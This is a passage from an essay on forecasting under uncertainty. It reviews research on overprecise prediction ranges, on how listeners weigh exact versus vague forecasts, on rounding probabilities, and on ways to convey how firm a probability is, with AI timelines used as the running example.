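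One likely cause of overprecision is that people think of too few ways in which things could turn out. Suppose that a forecaster imagines three outcomes and gives the lowest and the highest as a range. Even if the forecaster imagines outcomes in exactly the right proportions, the truth is like a fourth draw from the same set. Each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, and equally likely to be the lowest, so the truth has a 2 in 4 chance of falling outside the range. In general, a range based on n imagined outcomes has a hit rate of

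(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Three outcomes give 50%, which is close to what many experiments find for 90% ranges. A hit rate of 90% would take 19.

*Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2022) reviews several experiments in which people became less overconfident after researchers told them to consider alternatives or what they did not know. More information about the case does not necessarily reduce overconfidence. In a study by Oskamp (1965), psychologists who read more about a patient's life became more confident in their judgments without becoming correspondingly more accurate.

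Experts may also benefit from sounding sure. Moore and Bazerman (2023) argue in *Leadership & overconfidence* that expressing confidence gives leaders credibility and can win politicians votes, which may start an "arms race" in which each tries to seem more confident than their rivals. Moore and colleagues note that their volunteers had less to gain from bold claims than experts who appear in the media or sell books. But such rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because students who answer trivia questions for course credit also give ranges that are too narrow, though they have no public reputation to build.

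### Narrow ranges as reasonable guesses

Another explanation starts from the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that it makes much of the apparent overconfidence reasonable. They think that participants take a request for a 90% range as a request for the kind of guess people give in everyday life, and largely ignore the unfamiliar "90%". They point to three findings that simple overconfidence doesn't explain well:

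- People give ranges of about the same width whatever confidence the researcher asks for. In one study, 99% ranges were not reliably wider than 75% ranges.
- People don't expect their own ranges to do as well as the stated figure. Participants who had given ten 90% ranges estimated, on average, that six contained the answer.
- The hit rate depends on the format of the question. In one experiment, people who gave an 80% range in a single step had a hit rate of 39%. When people gave the two ends separately, by naming one number that they were 90% sure was too low and another that they were 90% sure was too high, the hit rate was 57%.

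The last finding is surprising because both formats should produce the same range. Dorst and Mandelkern explain the difference by how informative the answers are. "60 to 80 million" is a more informative answer about the population of the United Kingdom than "50 to 100 million". But when people are asked only for the lower end, "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million", so they have less reason to narrow the range. Dorst and Mandelkern also simulated people with perfectly calibrated beliefs who chose their answers by weighing accuracy against informativeness. Even a modest preference for informative answers made their ranges look far too precise.

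Hu and Simmons provide some independent evidence that stated ranges are a poor measure of how sure people feel. They asked American football fans to predict how many points a team would score, then let them bet that their prediction would be within 5 points. The width of a fan's 90% range had almost no relation to whether they bet (a correlation of −0.05). Fans' answers to direct questions about confidence predicted betting better, though still weakly (0.28).

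So a hit rate of 40% probably exaggerates how overconfident people are. This does not excuse an expert who tells a client "I'm 90% sure", because the client may take the figure literally when deciding how large a factory to build. The expert could keep the same range and state a lower figure.

The argument also leaves much of the error unexplained. Asking for the two ends separately raised the hit rate by 18 points, but it was still 23 points short of the 80% that people claimed. The football fans in Hu and Simmons's study gave their predictions a 60.5% chance, on average, of being within 5 points of the actual score, and were right 37.7% of the time. They could not have been narrowing a range to make it more informative, because the width was fixed. It was also fixed for the economists who put probabilities on the Philadelphia Fed's bands. But Dorst and Mandelkern point out that people who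 state probabilities err in both directions. They tend to be too sure on hard questions and not sure enough on easy ones, whereas the ranges they draw themselves are almost always too narrow.

Dorst raises a further doubt: most of these studies gave participants no good reason to be calibrated. Paying people for a 90% hit rate would not work, because they could give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one absurd range that is sure to miss. But a suitable scoring rule exists. Gneiting and Raftery describe one that, for a 90% range, charges

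width of the range + 20 × the distance by which the truth falls outside it

Raising the lower end by one unit reduces the penalty for width by one unit, but adds 20 units to the penalty whenever the truth lies below the range, so it is worth doing only while the chance of that is less than 1 in 20. The same applies to the upper end, so the best answer leaves a 5% chance on each side, which is an honest 90% range. If people remained just as overprecise under this rule, even with substantial rewards and a clear explanation, the case for calling their ranges reasonable would be much weaker.

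### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask for each end of the range separately. According to Hu and Simmons, Soll and Klayman (2004) suggested that two questions make people search their knowledge twice and so find a wider range of evidence. This explanation differs from Dorst and Mandelkern's, but the advice is the same. Experts can do this alone by asking themselves "What number am I 95% sure is too low?" before thinking about the upper end.

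A more thorough method is to ask for a full probability distribution. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided all the possible values into intervals, asked people to give each one a probability so that the total came to 100%, and calculated a 90% range from the answers. These ranges were wider than the ones people gave directly, and contained the truth more often. Supporters of the method think it makes people consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored.

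Hu and Simmons doubt that assigning a probability to every possible outcome makes people less confident. They suspect that some participants put a few per cent in every box because the form seems to require it, even when they think an outcome is impossible. To avoid this problem, they had everyone make a best guess and rate their confidence in it in the same way, but had only some participants also assign probabilities to all the outcomes. They had expected this to reduce confidence, but over ten studies, assigning the probabilities usually increased it.

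In the football study, 583 fans predicted a team's score. Those who then filled in a probability distribution rated their prediction about 4 percentage points more likely to fall within 5 points of the actual score than those who did not. In another study, 1,816 people answered questions such as what share of respondents would prefer Thanksgiving to Christmas. Filling in a distribution again raised their confidence, by 4 to 5 percentage points, whether they did it before or after making their best guess, but it did not make their guesses more accurate. A third study found no effect on confidence. Hu and Simmons conclude that dividing up the probabilities tends to reinforce what people already believe.

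Yet in most of the studies that allowed a comparison of the two methods, the ranges calculated from distributions were still wider than the ones people gave directly. Asking for a distribution may therefore help someone who only needs a safer range for planning, even if it leaves the expert feeling surer. But the width may depend partly on the form of the question. When Prims and Moore had people divide probability among the 11 scores that another participant could have got, the answers had more than twice the variance of the real scores, which is the opposite of overprecision. Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters also give full distributions, but they are still much too sure.

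The evidence for training is better. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned tournament forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of online training. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where possible, and watch for common biases, including overconfidence. Trainees also took a practice test in which they stated their confidence in each answer and then learned how accurate they had been.

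| Tournament forecasters | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training worked mainly by lowering forecasters' confidence, while teamwork worked mainly by making their forecasts more accurate. The benefit of training lasted the whole forecasting year, about nine months, whereas in earlier experiments it had faded over time and carried over only partly to other tasks. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular scores helped the benefit last, but they could not tell which parts of the training had worked.

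The volunteers were also unusually well educated and motivated, and even those who worked alone without training were much less overconfident than people in most laboratory studies. The questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and none stayed open for more than 549 days. Nobody has shown that an hour's training would help as much when an expert gives a range that spans decades and must wait decades to learn whether it was too narrow.

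## When listeners trust an exact prediction and when they distrust it

A forecast that names one year is less likely to come true than one that names the decade around it, yet many people find the one-year forecast more convincing. Psychologists call this conflict the preciseness paradox. In *To be convincing or to be right*, the Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (1990) found that people placed more confidence in exact statements than in vague ones. But when he asked which statement they would be more sceptical about, they also chose the exact one, according to a summary in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* by Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues.

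Listeners can reasonably trust an exact prediction, because it suggests that the speaker knows something, or distrust it, because it can turn out wrong in more ways. Which reason a listener thinks of first depends on the question, what else the speaker says, and whether anyone can check the prediction.

### Two ways to read a wide range

*Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts* (Løhre and Teigen, 2017) reports five experiments on how people connect the width of a range with its probability. Some participants saw a range and filled in a suitable probability, and others saw a probability and filled in a range. Many paired wide ranges with higher probabilities, which is the logical answer and which Løhre and Teigen call distributional. Many others paired narrow ranges with higher probabilities because they took a wide range as a sign that the expert was unsure, a response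 called associative. Distributional answers were somewhat more common when people could compare wide and narrow ranges directly, and associative answers were slightly more common when each person saw only one range, as when someone hears a single expert interviewed on the radio.

In the follow-up study by Løhre and colleagues, 923 people in Britain, Norway and the United States read forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists. One team might predict a temperature rise of 1.1 to 6.4°C by the end of the century, and the other a rise of 2.2 to 5.4°C. When asked which forecast conveyed more certainty, most people chose the narrow one. When asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct, about 40% chose the wide one and 25% the narrow one. Across both kinds of question, 45% associated certainty with the narrow range and 26% with the wide one.

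The narrow range does convey more certainty, since a team that offers one presumably thinks it knows more. But every temperature in the narrow range is also in the wide one, so the narrow forecast cannot be more likely to be correct. A quarter of the participants therefore judged how likely the forecast was to be correct by how certain the team seemed.

Listeners are much less likely to mistake a narrow range for certainty when the expert states a probability. In a volcano experiment by Teigen and colleagues, 250 people read that one geologist expected lava to flow 25 to 35 km and another expected 5 to 55 km. Neither geologist gave a probability. Before the eruption, 88% of participants thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and 87% thought that geologist had the more advanced models. In the same team's flood experiment, the narrow range came with a probability of 50%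 and the wide one with 90%. There, 87% thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain, and 58% thought that geologist had the better models. The two stories differ in other ways, but the reversal is large. Listeners seem to infer confidence from the width of the range when the speaker doesn't state it, so an expert who says "between 2029 and 2055" without adding "80%" may just sound ignorant.

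### Exact numbers as a sign of knowledge

People treat exact figures much as they treat narrow ranges. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer had participants judge speakers who answered questions with figures such as "2,611 miles" or "2,600 miles". Participants thought the speakers who gave more exact figures were more confident, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In a second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of goods in a game. Audience members suggested prices such as $60 or $63, and the players then chose who would advise them in later rounds. They clearly preferred those who had given more exact prices, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*.

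One explanation is that listeners expect speakers to give as much detail as is useful and no more. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) asked 45 people to compare two reports of a marathon, one giving the winner's time as 2 hours 48 minutes and the other as 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Of them, 82% thought the second report was more likely to mean a close finish, because there would be little point in mentioning hundredths of a second if the winner had been minutes ahead. This reasoning assumes the speaker is competent and honest, and Zhang and Schwarz found that exact numbers lost their extra influence once listeners had reason to doubt either.

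Treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge can also be a good strategy. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments in which pairs of people conferred about a target, such as a face they had to identify, when only one partner had strong information. The better-informed partner tended to prevail by being more confident, and often by suggesting an answer first. This worked about as well over a computer link as face to face, so what the partners said probably mattered more than their manner. The heuristic has held up fairly well, and *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) describes its support as consistent and cites a replication from the same year.

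However, these tasks differ from forecasting. Somebody who says "2,611 miles" may have looked it up, and somebody who says "$63" may have seen the price tag, but nobody can look up the year in which AI will first do every office job.

### What happens when a confident speaker is wrong

Confidence hurts a speaker's credibility when listeners discover that it was misplaced. Tenney and colleagues (2007) gave people hypothetical testimony from eyewitnesses, some more confident than others, and then revealed that a witness had made an error. The error greatly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less damage to a hesitant one's. The researchers concluded that people assume a speaker is calibrated until they have evidence of how well the speaker's confidence matches accuracy, and then judge the speaker by that match.

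Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with money at stake. They asked 184 people, most of them students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants made each estimate, received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could then revise their estimate. The adviser named a ten-pound band and stated a confidence in it, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unsure ones. For the first five photographs, participants then learned the true weight. Accurate advisers named the right band all five times, and inaccurate ones missed by two to four bands each time.

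The table shows how likely each record would be if the adviser were calibrated and gave the average confidence every time.

| Adviser | Confidence | Right in five attempts | Chance of this record if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and accurate | 95% | 5 | 77% |
| Unsure and accurate | 30% | 5 | 0.2% |
| Confident and inaccurate | 95% | 0 | About 1 in 3 million |
| Unsure and inaccurate | 30% | 0 | 17% |

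Of the advisers who missed every time, the unsure one had more or less warned of it, but the confident one could not have been calibrated. Participants seem to have noticed, because they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong, although confidence helped the accurate ones.

In a second study, by contrast, participants either could not see the advisers' records or had to pay to see them, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the record that might have shown the confidence was unjustified. Long-range forecasts resemble this second study because a forecaster can be influential for years before there is any record to check.

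### Unsure speakers and uncertain advice

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) distinguish between an adviser who is unsure and one who states firmly that the outcome is uncertain. They argue that even if people trust confidence, it doesn't follow that experts should hide their doubts. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

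As in earlier research, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. One exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

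People can like an adviser without following the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice …?*, ran 12 further studies with 17,615 people, who could win money for accurate predictions. In one, participants predicted the total score of an American football game and then saw a statistical model's best prediction, which was 45 points. Some also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Everyone then decided whether to submit their own prediction or the model's.

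Adding the range made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. The effect went in this direction in nine of the ten studies of sport and was statistically significant in five. Where people chose between the two predictions, the range raised the share who took the advice by about 3 percentage points. The effect did not depend on the range's confidence level (75% or 95%) or on whether people had seen the adviser's record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range lets people see when their own guess is unreasonable.

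An effect of 3 points is small, and in most of these studies the adviser was a statistical model, which has no reputation for boldness to gain or lose. Still, the results show that speakers need not lose trust by stating their uncertainty. They also fit the climate research better than they first appear to, because in the experiments by Løhre and colleagues the alternative to a wide range was a narrow one. Here the range accompanied an exact best guess, so the adviser gave up no information by including it. Løhre and colleagues suggest giving both a narrow and a wide range to satisfy both kinds of reader, though they warn that this makes the message more complicated. For the office-jobs forecast, the equivalent would be to give the median year along with the 80% range.

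Claiming to be certain is a poor way to sound reliable. In the first of nine studies by Teigen and Juanchich, 320 people imagined asking in a pub about driving distances. Alfred says that one town is 50 miles away. Bruno, asked about another town, says either that he is certain it is 50 miles away or that he is not certain. Even when Bruno claimed to be certain, 58% thought Alfred was more confident. In his lecture *The two faces of probability* (2025), Teigen gives several possible reasons. Saying it is certain that Jack has two cars suggests that somebody has doubted it and that the number is a judgment rather than a plain fact. It also leaves open the possibility that Jack has three.

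The forecast "AI will do every office job in 2031" may therefore be more persuasive than "I am certain that AI will do every office job in 2031", although listeners can't tell from the plain version how sure the speaker is.

### When exactness should count against a speaker

Bayes' rule shows when a listener should be impressed by an exact prediction and when to be suspicious. Suppose that 20% of the people who talk about some future technology are well informed. A listener hears one of them name a year. The chance that this speaker is informed is

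(share of all speakers who are informed and name a year) ÷ (share of all speakers who name a year)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 speakers, 200 are informed. In a field where the evidence barely narrows down the date, 10% of the informed speakers might name a single year, compared with 50% of the others, so 20 informed speakers and 400 others would name one. In a field where good evidence establishes the date, all the informed speakers might name a year, compared with 10% of the others, so 200 informed speakers and 80 others would name one.

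| | Evidence leaves the date open | Evidence fixes the date |
|---|---|---|
| Informed speakers who name a year | 20 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Other speakers who name a year | 400 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Chance that a speaker who names a year is informed | 5% | 71% |
| Chance that a speaker who names no year is informed | 31% | 0% |

Naming a year lowers the chance that the speaker is informed from 20% to about 5% in one field and raises it to about 71% in the other. The change depends on how often informed people name a year compared with everyone else. If both groups did so equally often, the chance would stay at 20%.

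Astronomers can predict the next eclipse to the minute, so listeners should doubt a supposed astronomer who would only say "some time this decade". Much of the disagreement over dates for advanced AI is about whether listeners should expect similar exactness from experts on that subject. People who think that progress follows a steady, measurable trend will expect informed speakers to be fairly exact, while those who think it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet will regard a named year as a bad sign. The exactness of the speakers' predictions can't settle this disagreement, because the two groups interpret exactness differently.

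Some listeners seem to reason this way. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and to think moderately confident forecasters were more expert. This difference disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome was highly predictable, as the right-hand column implies.

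Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. An adviser could even seem more expert by being less confident on average, if their confidence varied more. Listeners have good reason to reward this variation, since an adviser who is equally sure of everything isn't distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

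The percentages in this calculation are invented, and nobody has measured how often informed and uninformed people name exact years in AI forecasts. The calculation also estimates whether the speaker is informed, not whether the year is right. An uninformed speaker can name the right year by luck, so listeners who learn that a speaker is probably uninformed should return to what they believed before, not conclude that the year is wrong. They should also check that the speaker did name the year, since journalists can turn a range into a date, as press coverage of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* shows.

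### The case for distrust

A better reason to distrust an exact prediction than its exactness alone is that the forecaster's method may not support it. Suppose a forecaster extends a trend in which an ability doubles every four to seven months, and thinks AI needs eight to twelve more doublings before it can do every office job. The wait could then be anything from 32 months (eight doublings of four months each) to 84 months (twelve of seven). If the forecaster named a particular month, that exactness would not come from the method. If the doubling time were always between 5.0 and 5.2 months, and exactly ten doublings were needed, the wait would be 50 to 52 months, and the forecaster could fairly name the quarter.

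That calculation considers only the trend. Listeners also have reason to distrust a speaker who ignores known sources of error. Progress might slow, or AI might do well on tests but badly in real offices. Experts in general also have a record of overconfidence. For example, the finance chiefs' 80% ranges for stock returns were right 36% of the time. A forecaster who knows that record and still gives a narrow range should be able to explain why it does not apply. Gaertig and Simmons recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the website FiveThirtyEight instead told readers that the models were meant to give a range of possibilities and not "one precise future".

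Critics also point out that forecasters who name bold dates win attention and risk little. In a passage from *Expert Political Judgment* quoted on the website Stafforini, Tetlock reports that experts who habitually weighed opposing arguments were less overconfident than others (a correlation of 0.37) and received less public attention (0.28). He thought the influence ran both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. The correlations are modest, so many well-known experts must have been careful.

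An experiment by Don Moore suggests that competition can lead advisers to give more exact answers. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reproduces a press report of a conference talk, describes a game in which people bought advice from competing advisers. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more exact as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when each buyer could only take or leave one adviser's advice. In the later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this tendency.

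Competition of this kind stops exactness from being a useful sign that a speaker is informed. In the table's field where the evidence fixes the date, a speaker who names a year has a 71% chance of being informed if only 10% of uninformed speakers name one. If half of the uninformed learn to name one, the chance falls to 33%. If they all do, it falls to 20%, the listener's estimate before anyone spoke.

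### Forecasters who cannot be caught out

People who name dates can reply that those who don't can never be shown to be wrong. A prediction that AI will do every office job in 2031 can be checked by 2032, but somebody who says that AI "could transform office work in the coming years" can claim success almost whatever happens. Most real-world forecasts describe both the event and its likelihood too unclearly for researchers to score, according to *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, a paper on the website of the American research organisation MITRE.

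Studies of how people judge forecasts once the outcome is known support this complaint. In one experiment by Teigen and colleagues, 180 Norwegian students read two hydrologists' forecasts for a lake. One said the water would most likely rise by 40 cm, the other by 20 to 60 cm. Before learning the outcome, 59% of the students thought the hydrologist who gave the single figure was more certain, and 20% thought the one who gave the range was. The students then learned that the water had risen by 40, 50, 60 or 70 cm. They favoured the single figure when it was exactly right and the range in every other case. They also rated the hydrologists' expertise and how much they would trust their future forecasts. The hydrologist who gave the range received similar ratings at 40, 50 and 60 cm, and lower ones only at 70 cm.

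A wide range can even make up for a less accurate best guess. In another of the team's experiments, a flood reached 8 km. Some participants judged a geologist who had predicted 2 to 8 km, with 5 km most likely, and others judged one who had predicted 5 to 7 km, with 6 km most likely. The geologist with the wide range seemed more correct, although the other's best guess was closer. Telling participants that the wide range had a probability of 90% and the narrow one 70% made no difference.

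So forecasters benefit from an exact prediction before the outcome is known and from a broad one afterwards. Vague words such as "can" give them some of both benefits. Teigen and colleagues told 195 other students that experts expected the lake to rise by 20 to 60 cm, and asked them to complete the sentence "The water level can rise by … cm". Most (79%) wrote 60. Those who had written 60 still thought the statement reasonably correct after hearing that the water had risen by 70 cm. Similarly, a speaker who says that something "can" happen by 2031 benefits from naming a striking date while hardly committing to it.

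Teigen found a similar effect with probability words. One forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster had a higher probability in mind. But when he told a different group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds of them said the first forecaster had been more right. This is because "possible" draws attention to the chance that the event will happen, and "not quite certain" to the chance that it won't.

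The reply works against vague forecasters, but not against everyone who declines to name a year. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that AI will first do every office job between 2029 and 2055, and says what counts as an office job, has taken a risk. The range will have missed if this happens in 2028 or hasn't happened by the end of 2055. But it would take almost three decades to find out that the range ended too early, and the forecaster may have retired by then. Forecasters who give long ranges can meet this objection by adding shorter-term forecasts, such as the probability that AI will be able to do a particular office job by the end of next year.

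## How finely a probability should be stated, and when none is justified

A forecaster who gives AI a 23% chance of being able to do a particular office job by the end of next year may have to explain why the figure isn't 22%, or just "about a quarter". Critics say that dividing probabilities this finely is false precision. Mark Lowenthal makes this objection in a leading textbook on intelligence work, where he asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

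Part of the complaint is that the last digit carries no information. The expected Brier score measures how much accuracy rounding could lose. For someone who is well calibrated at 23%, rounding to 20% adds the square of 0.03, or 0.0009, to an expected score of 0.177, worsening it by about half a per cent. Rounding does more harm near the ends of the scale. Moving an accurate 1% to 5% makes the expected score 16% worse.

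### What rounding costs

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss in the forecasting tournament that Mellers, Moore and their colleagues had studied. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, as if the forecaster had used a vaguer expression.

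Two bins represent phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three represent "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, so every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Seven represent a scale of probability words, with either equal steps or the unequal steps that American intelligence agencies have used since 2015. For each question, the researchers calculated the percentage by which rounding worsened a group's average Brier score. A rise from 0.160 to 0.200, for example, is a loss of 25%. They counted questions instead of single forecasts because thousands of forecasts on one question are not independent evidence.

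| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Loss with 7 official bins | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the tournament's top 2%, lost by far the most accuracy. Their large percentage losses come largely from forecasts close to 0 or 100%, where a good forecaster's score is already near zero, so even a small added error is a large percentage of it. A calibrated forecaster who says 1% would lose 38% with seven equal bins, 248% with three and 582% with two, much like the superforecasters in the table. But superforecasters also lost accuracy in the middle of the scale. With seven equal bins, the loss ranged from 1.8% for forecasts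 near 50% to 16.2% for those between 72% and 85%.

For forecasters as a whole, rounding probabilities to seven bins worsened scores very little. At the ends of the scale, rounding slightly improved the median score, probably because it made overconfident forecasts less extreme.

The researchers also looked for the smallest number of equal bins into which forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. It averaged 6.1 per question and was above seven for 42% of them. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. For a man of average age and skill who was not a superforecaster, the paper's regression implies only about 3.6. Training, teamwork and a better forecasting record were associated with more bins, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference. People who avoided round numbers did no better on this measure, so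 an unrounded figure isn't good evidence of skill.

Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, reports from the tournament research that superforecasters' forecasts become measurably less accurate when rounded to the nearest ten percentage points, but not when rounded to the nearest five. This supports stating 25% rather than 20% or 30%, but does not show whether 23% is better than 25%. It therefore does not quite support the blogger Scott Alexander's claim, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), that the extra digit adds information when superforecasters say 23%.

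Lewis replies that an undetected loss may still exist. A forecaster who cannot reliably tell 42% from 43% may still be right slightly more than half the time about which is higher. The loss would also be hard to detect, because an observer would need about 1,400 independent forecasts at the same figure to have an 80% chance of distinguishing events that happen 23% of the time from those that happen 20% of the time.

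Rounding therefore does not make a careful forecaster more accurate, although keeping the last digit will rarely change a decision. This conclusion applies to forecasts like those in the tournament, which people made an average of 76 days before the question closed. The study does not show how many bins anyone could use when forecasting the state of AI in 2040.

### Whether numbers make people rash

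False precision might also do harm by making guesses look scientific. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said it avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials, most of them senior American officers, and 3,017 people recruited online.

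In one experiment, participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free three aid workers held by the Islamic State in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Everyone rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

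Stating probabilities as numbers did not make people more willing to act. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage story, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The online participants were also more cautious with numbers. In the main group of 208 officials, who read three stories, support for acting was almost the same with words as with numbers.

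The numbers may have seemed to make people more cautious partly because they implied worse odds than the words did. One version called harm to civilians "unlikely", and the other gave it a 35% chance, the midpoint of the range assigned to that word. According to a review that the researchers cite, people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Readers given numbers could also multiply 65% by 80% and see that the raid had only a 52% chance of success. The experiment cannot separate these effects, and the worse odds could have hidden some tendency of numbers to embolden people. But numbers did not significantly raise support for acting in any of the nine versions of the stories.

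People did worse with numbers when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or a set of seven phrases. To compare the answers fairly, Friedman and colleagues converted both kinds to the same seven values. The officials' Brier scores were 14% worse with numbers, and the online participants' were 11% worse. Other ways of interpreting the phrases reduced the gaps to between 4% and 8%.

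The officials' numbers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, while their phrases were only 19 points away. A possible reason is that someone who wants to leave a little room for doubt may start at 100% and come down to 95%, whereas "very likely" covers much lower figures. Most of the harm came from the weakest forecasters. Among participants who scored above the median, using numbers made no significant difference.

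Training might be a better remedy than banning numbers. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. Statements they called 90% likely were true only about 60% of the time (ScienceBlog, *Military Leaders Think They Know More Than They Do*), but two minutes of training helped considerably.

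### Two people who both say 50%

A probability, however precisely stated, doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it. Suppose Ann says there is a 50% chance that the next toss of a fair coin will land heads, and Ben says there is a 50% chance that a new company's next rocket will reach orbit. Ben knows nothing about the company and thinks every long-run success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

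For a bet today, the two figures mean the same thing, since a ticket that pays $10 if the event happens is worth $5 under either. Many people would still rather bet on the coin, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

New evidence affects the two forecasts differently. If the coin lands heads, Ann still gives the next toss 50%. If the rocket reaches orbit, Ben should give the next launch 67%, and after ten successes in a row he should give it 92%. The formula for someone who starts where Ben did is

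(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

The difference matters if they can wait before betting. Suppose each can watch one attempt and then bet that the next will turn out the same way. Ben's chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%, while Ann's stays at 50%. Ben should therefore be willing to pay to watch the first launch, but Ann has no reason to pay to see a toss.

Alexander uses a similar example to argue that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that listeners can ask how much the speaker knows. That is a fair account of what 50% means, but readers of a published forecast usually can't ask, so the forecaster needs some way to tell them how firm the number is.

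### Ways of showing how firm a number is

Many organisations state probabilities using a fixed list of words. The American intelligence directive ICD 203 and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) both define their probability words, but their definitions differ.

| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
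| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

These words determine how finely a writer states a probability, but they don't show how firm it is. Ann and Ben would both choose the term in the middle row. Intelligence analysts can add a level of confidence. This is supposed to describe the basis for a judgment, but analysts often use it in place of a probability. In 2017 the American agencies reported that Vladimir Putin had interfered in the previous year's presidential election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this judgment, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues point out in the tournament study that the report's key judgments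 used none of the official probability terms. A reader could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely or thought the evidence was thinner.

The IPCC separates likelihood from confidence more clearly. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how much the experts agree. Ann's and Ben's forecasts would both be "about as likely as not", but Ann's would have very high confidence and Ben's very low. When the evidence is poor, the panel can describe it without giving a likelihood.

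A forecaster can also give a range of probabilities, such as "10 to 90%" for the rocket. The range shows that the forecaster is unsure of the probability, but it leaves the meaning of its ends unclear and makes no difference to a single bet. If Ben thinks the success rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10% and 90%, his probability for the next launch is still 50%.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control artificial general intelligence, but prefers to show the whole spread of possible risks because some inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The spread can show which inputs deserve more research, but anyone who has to act before that research is done still needs to combine the spread into one figure.

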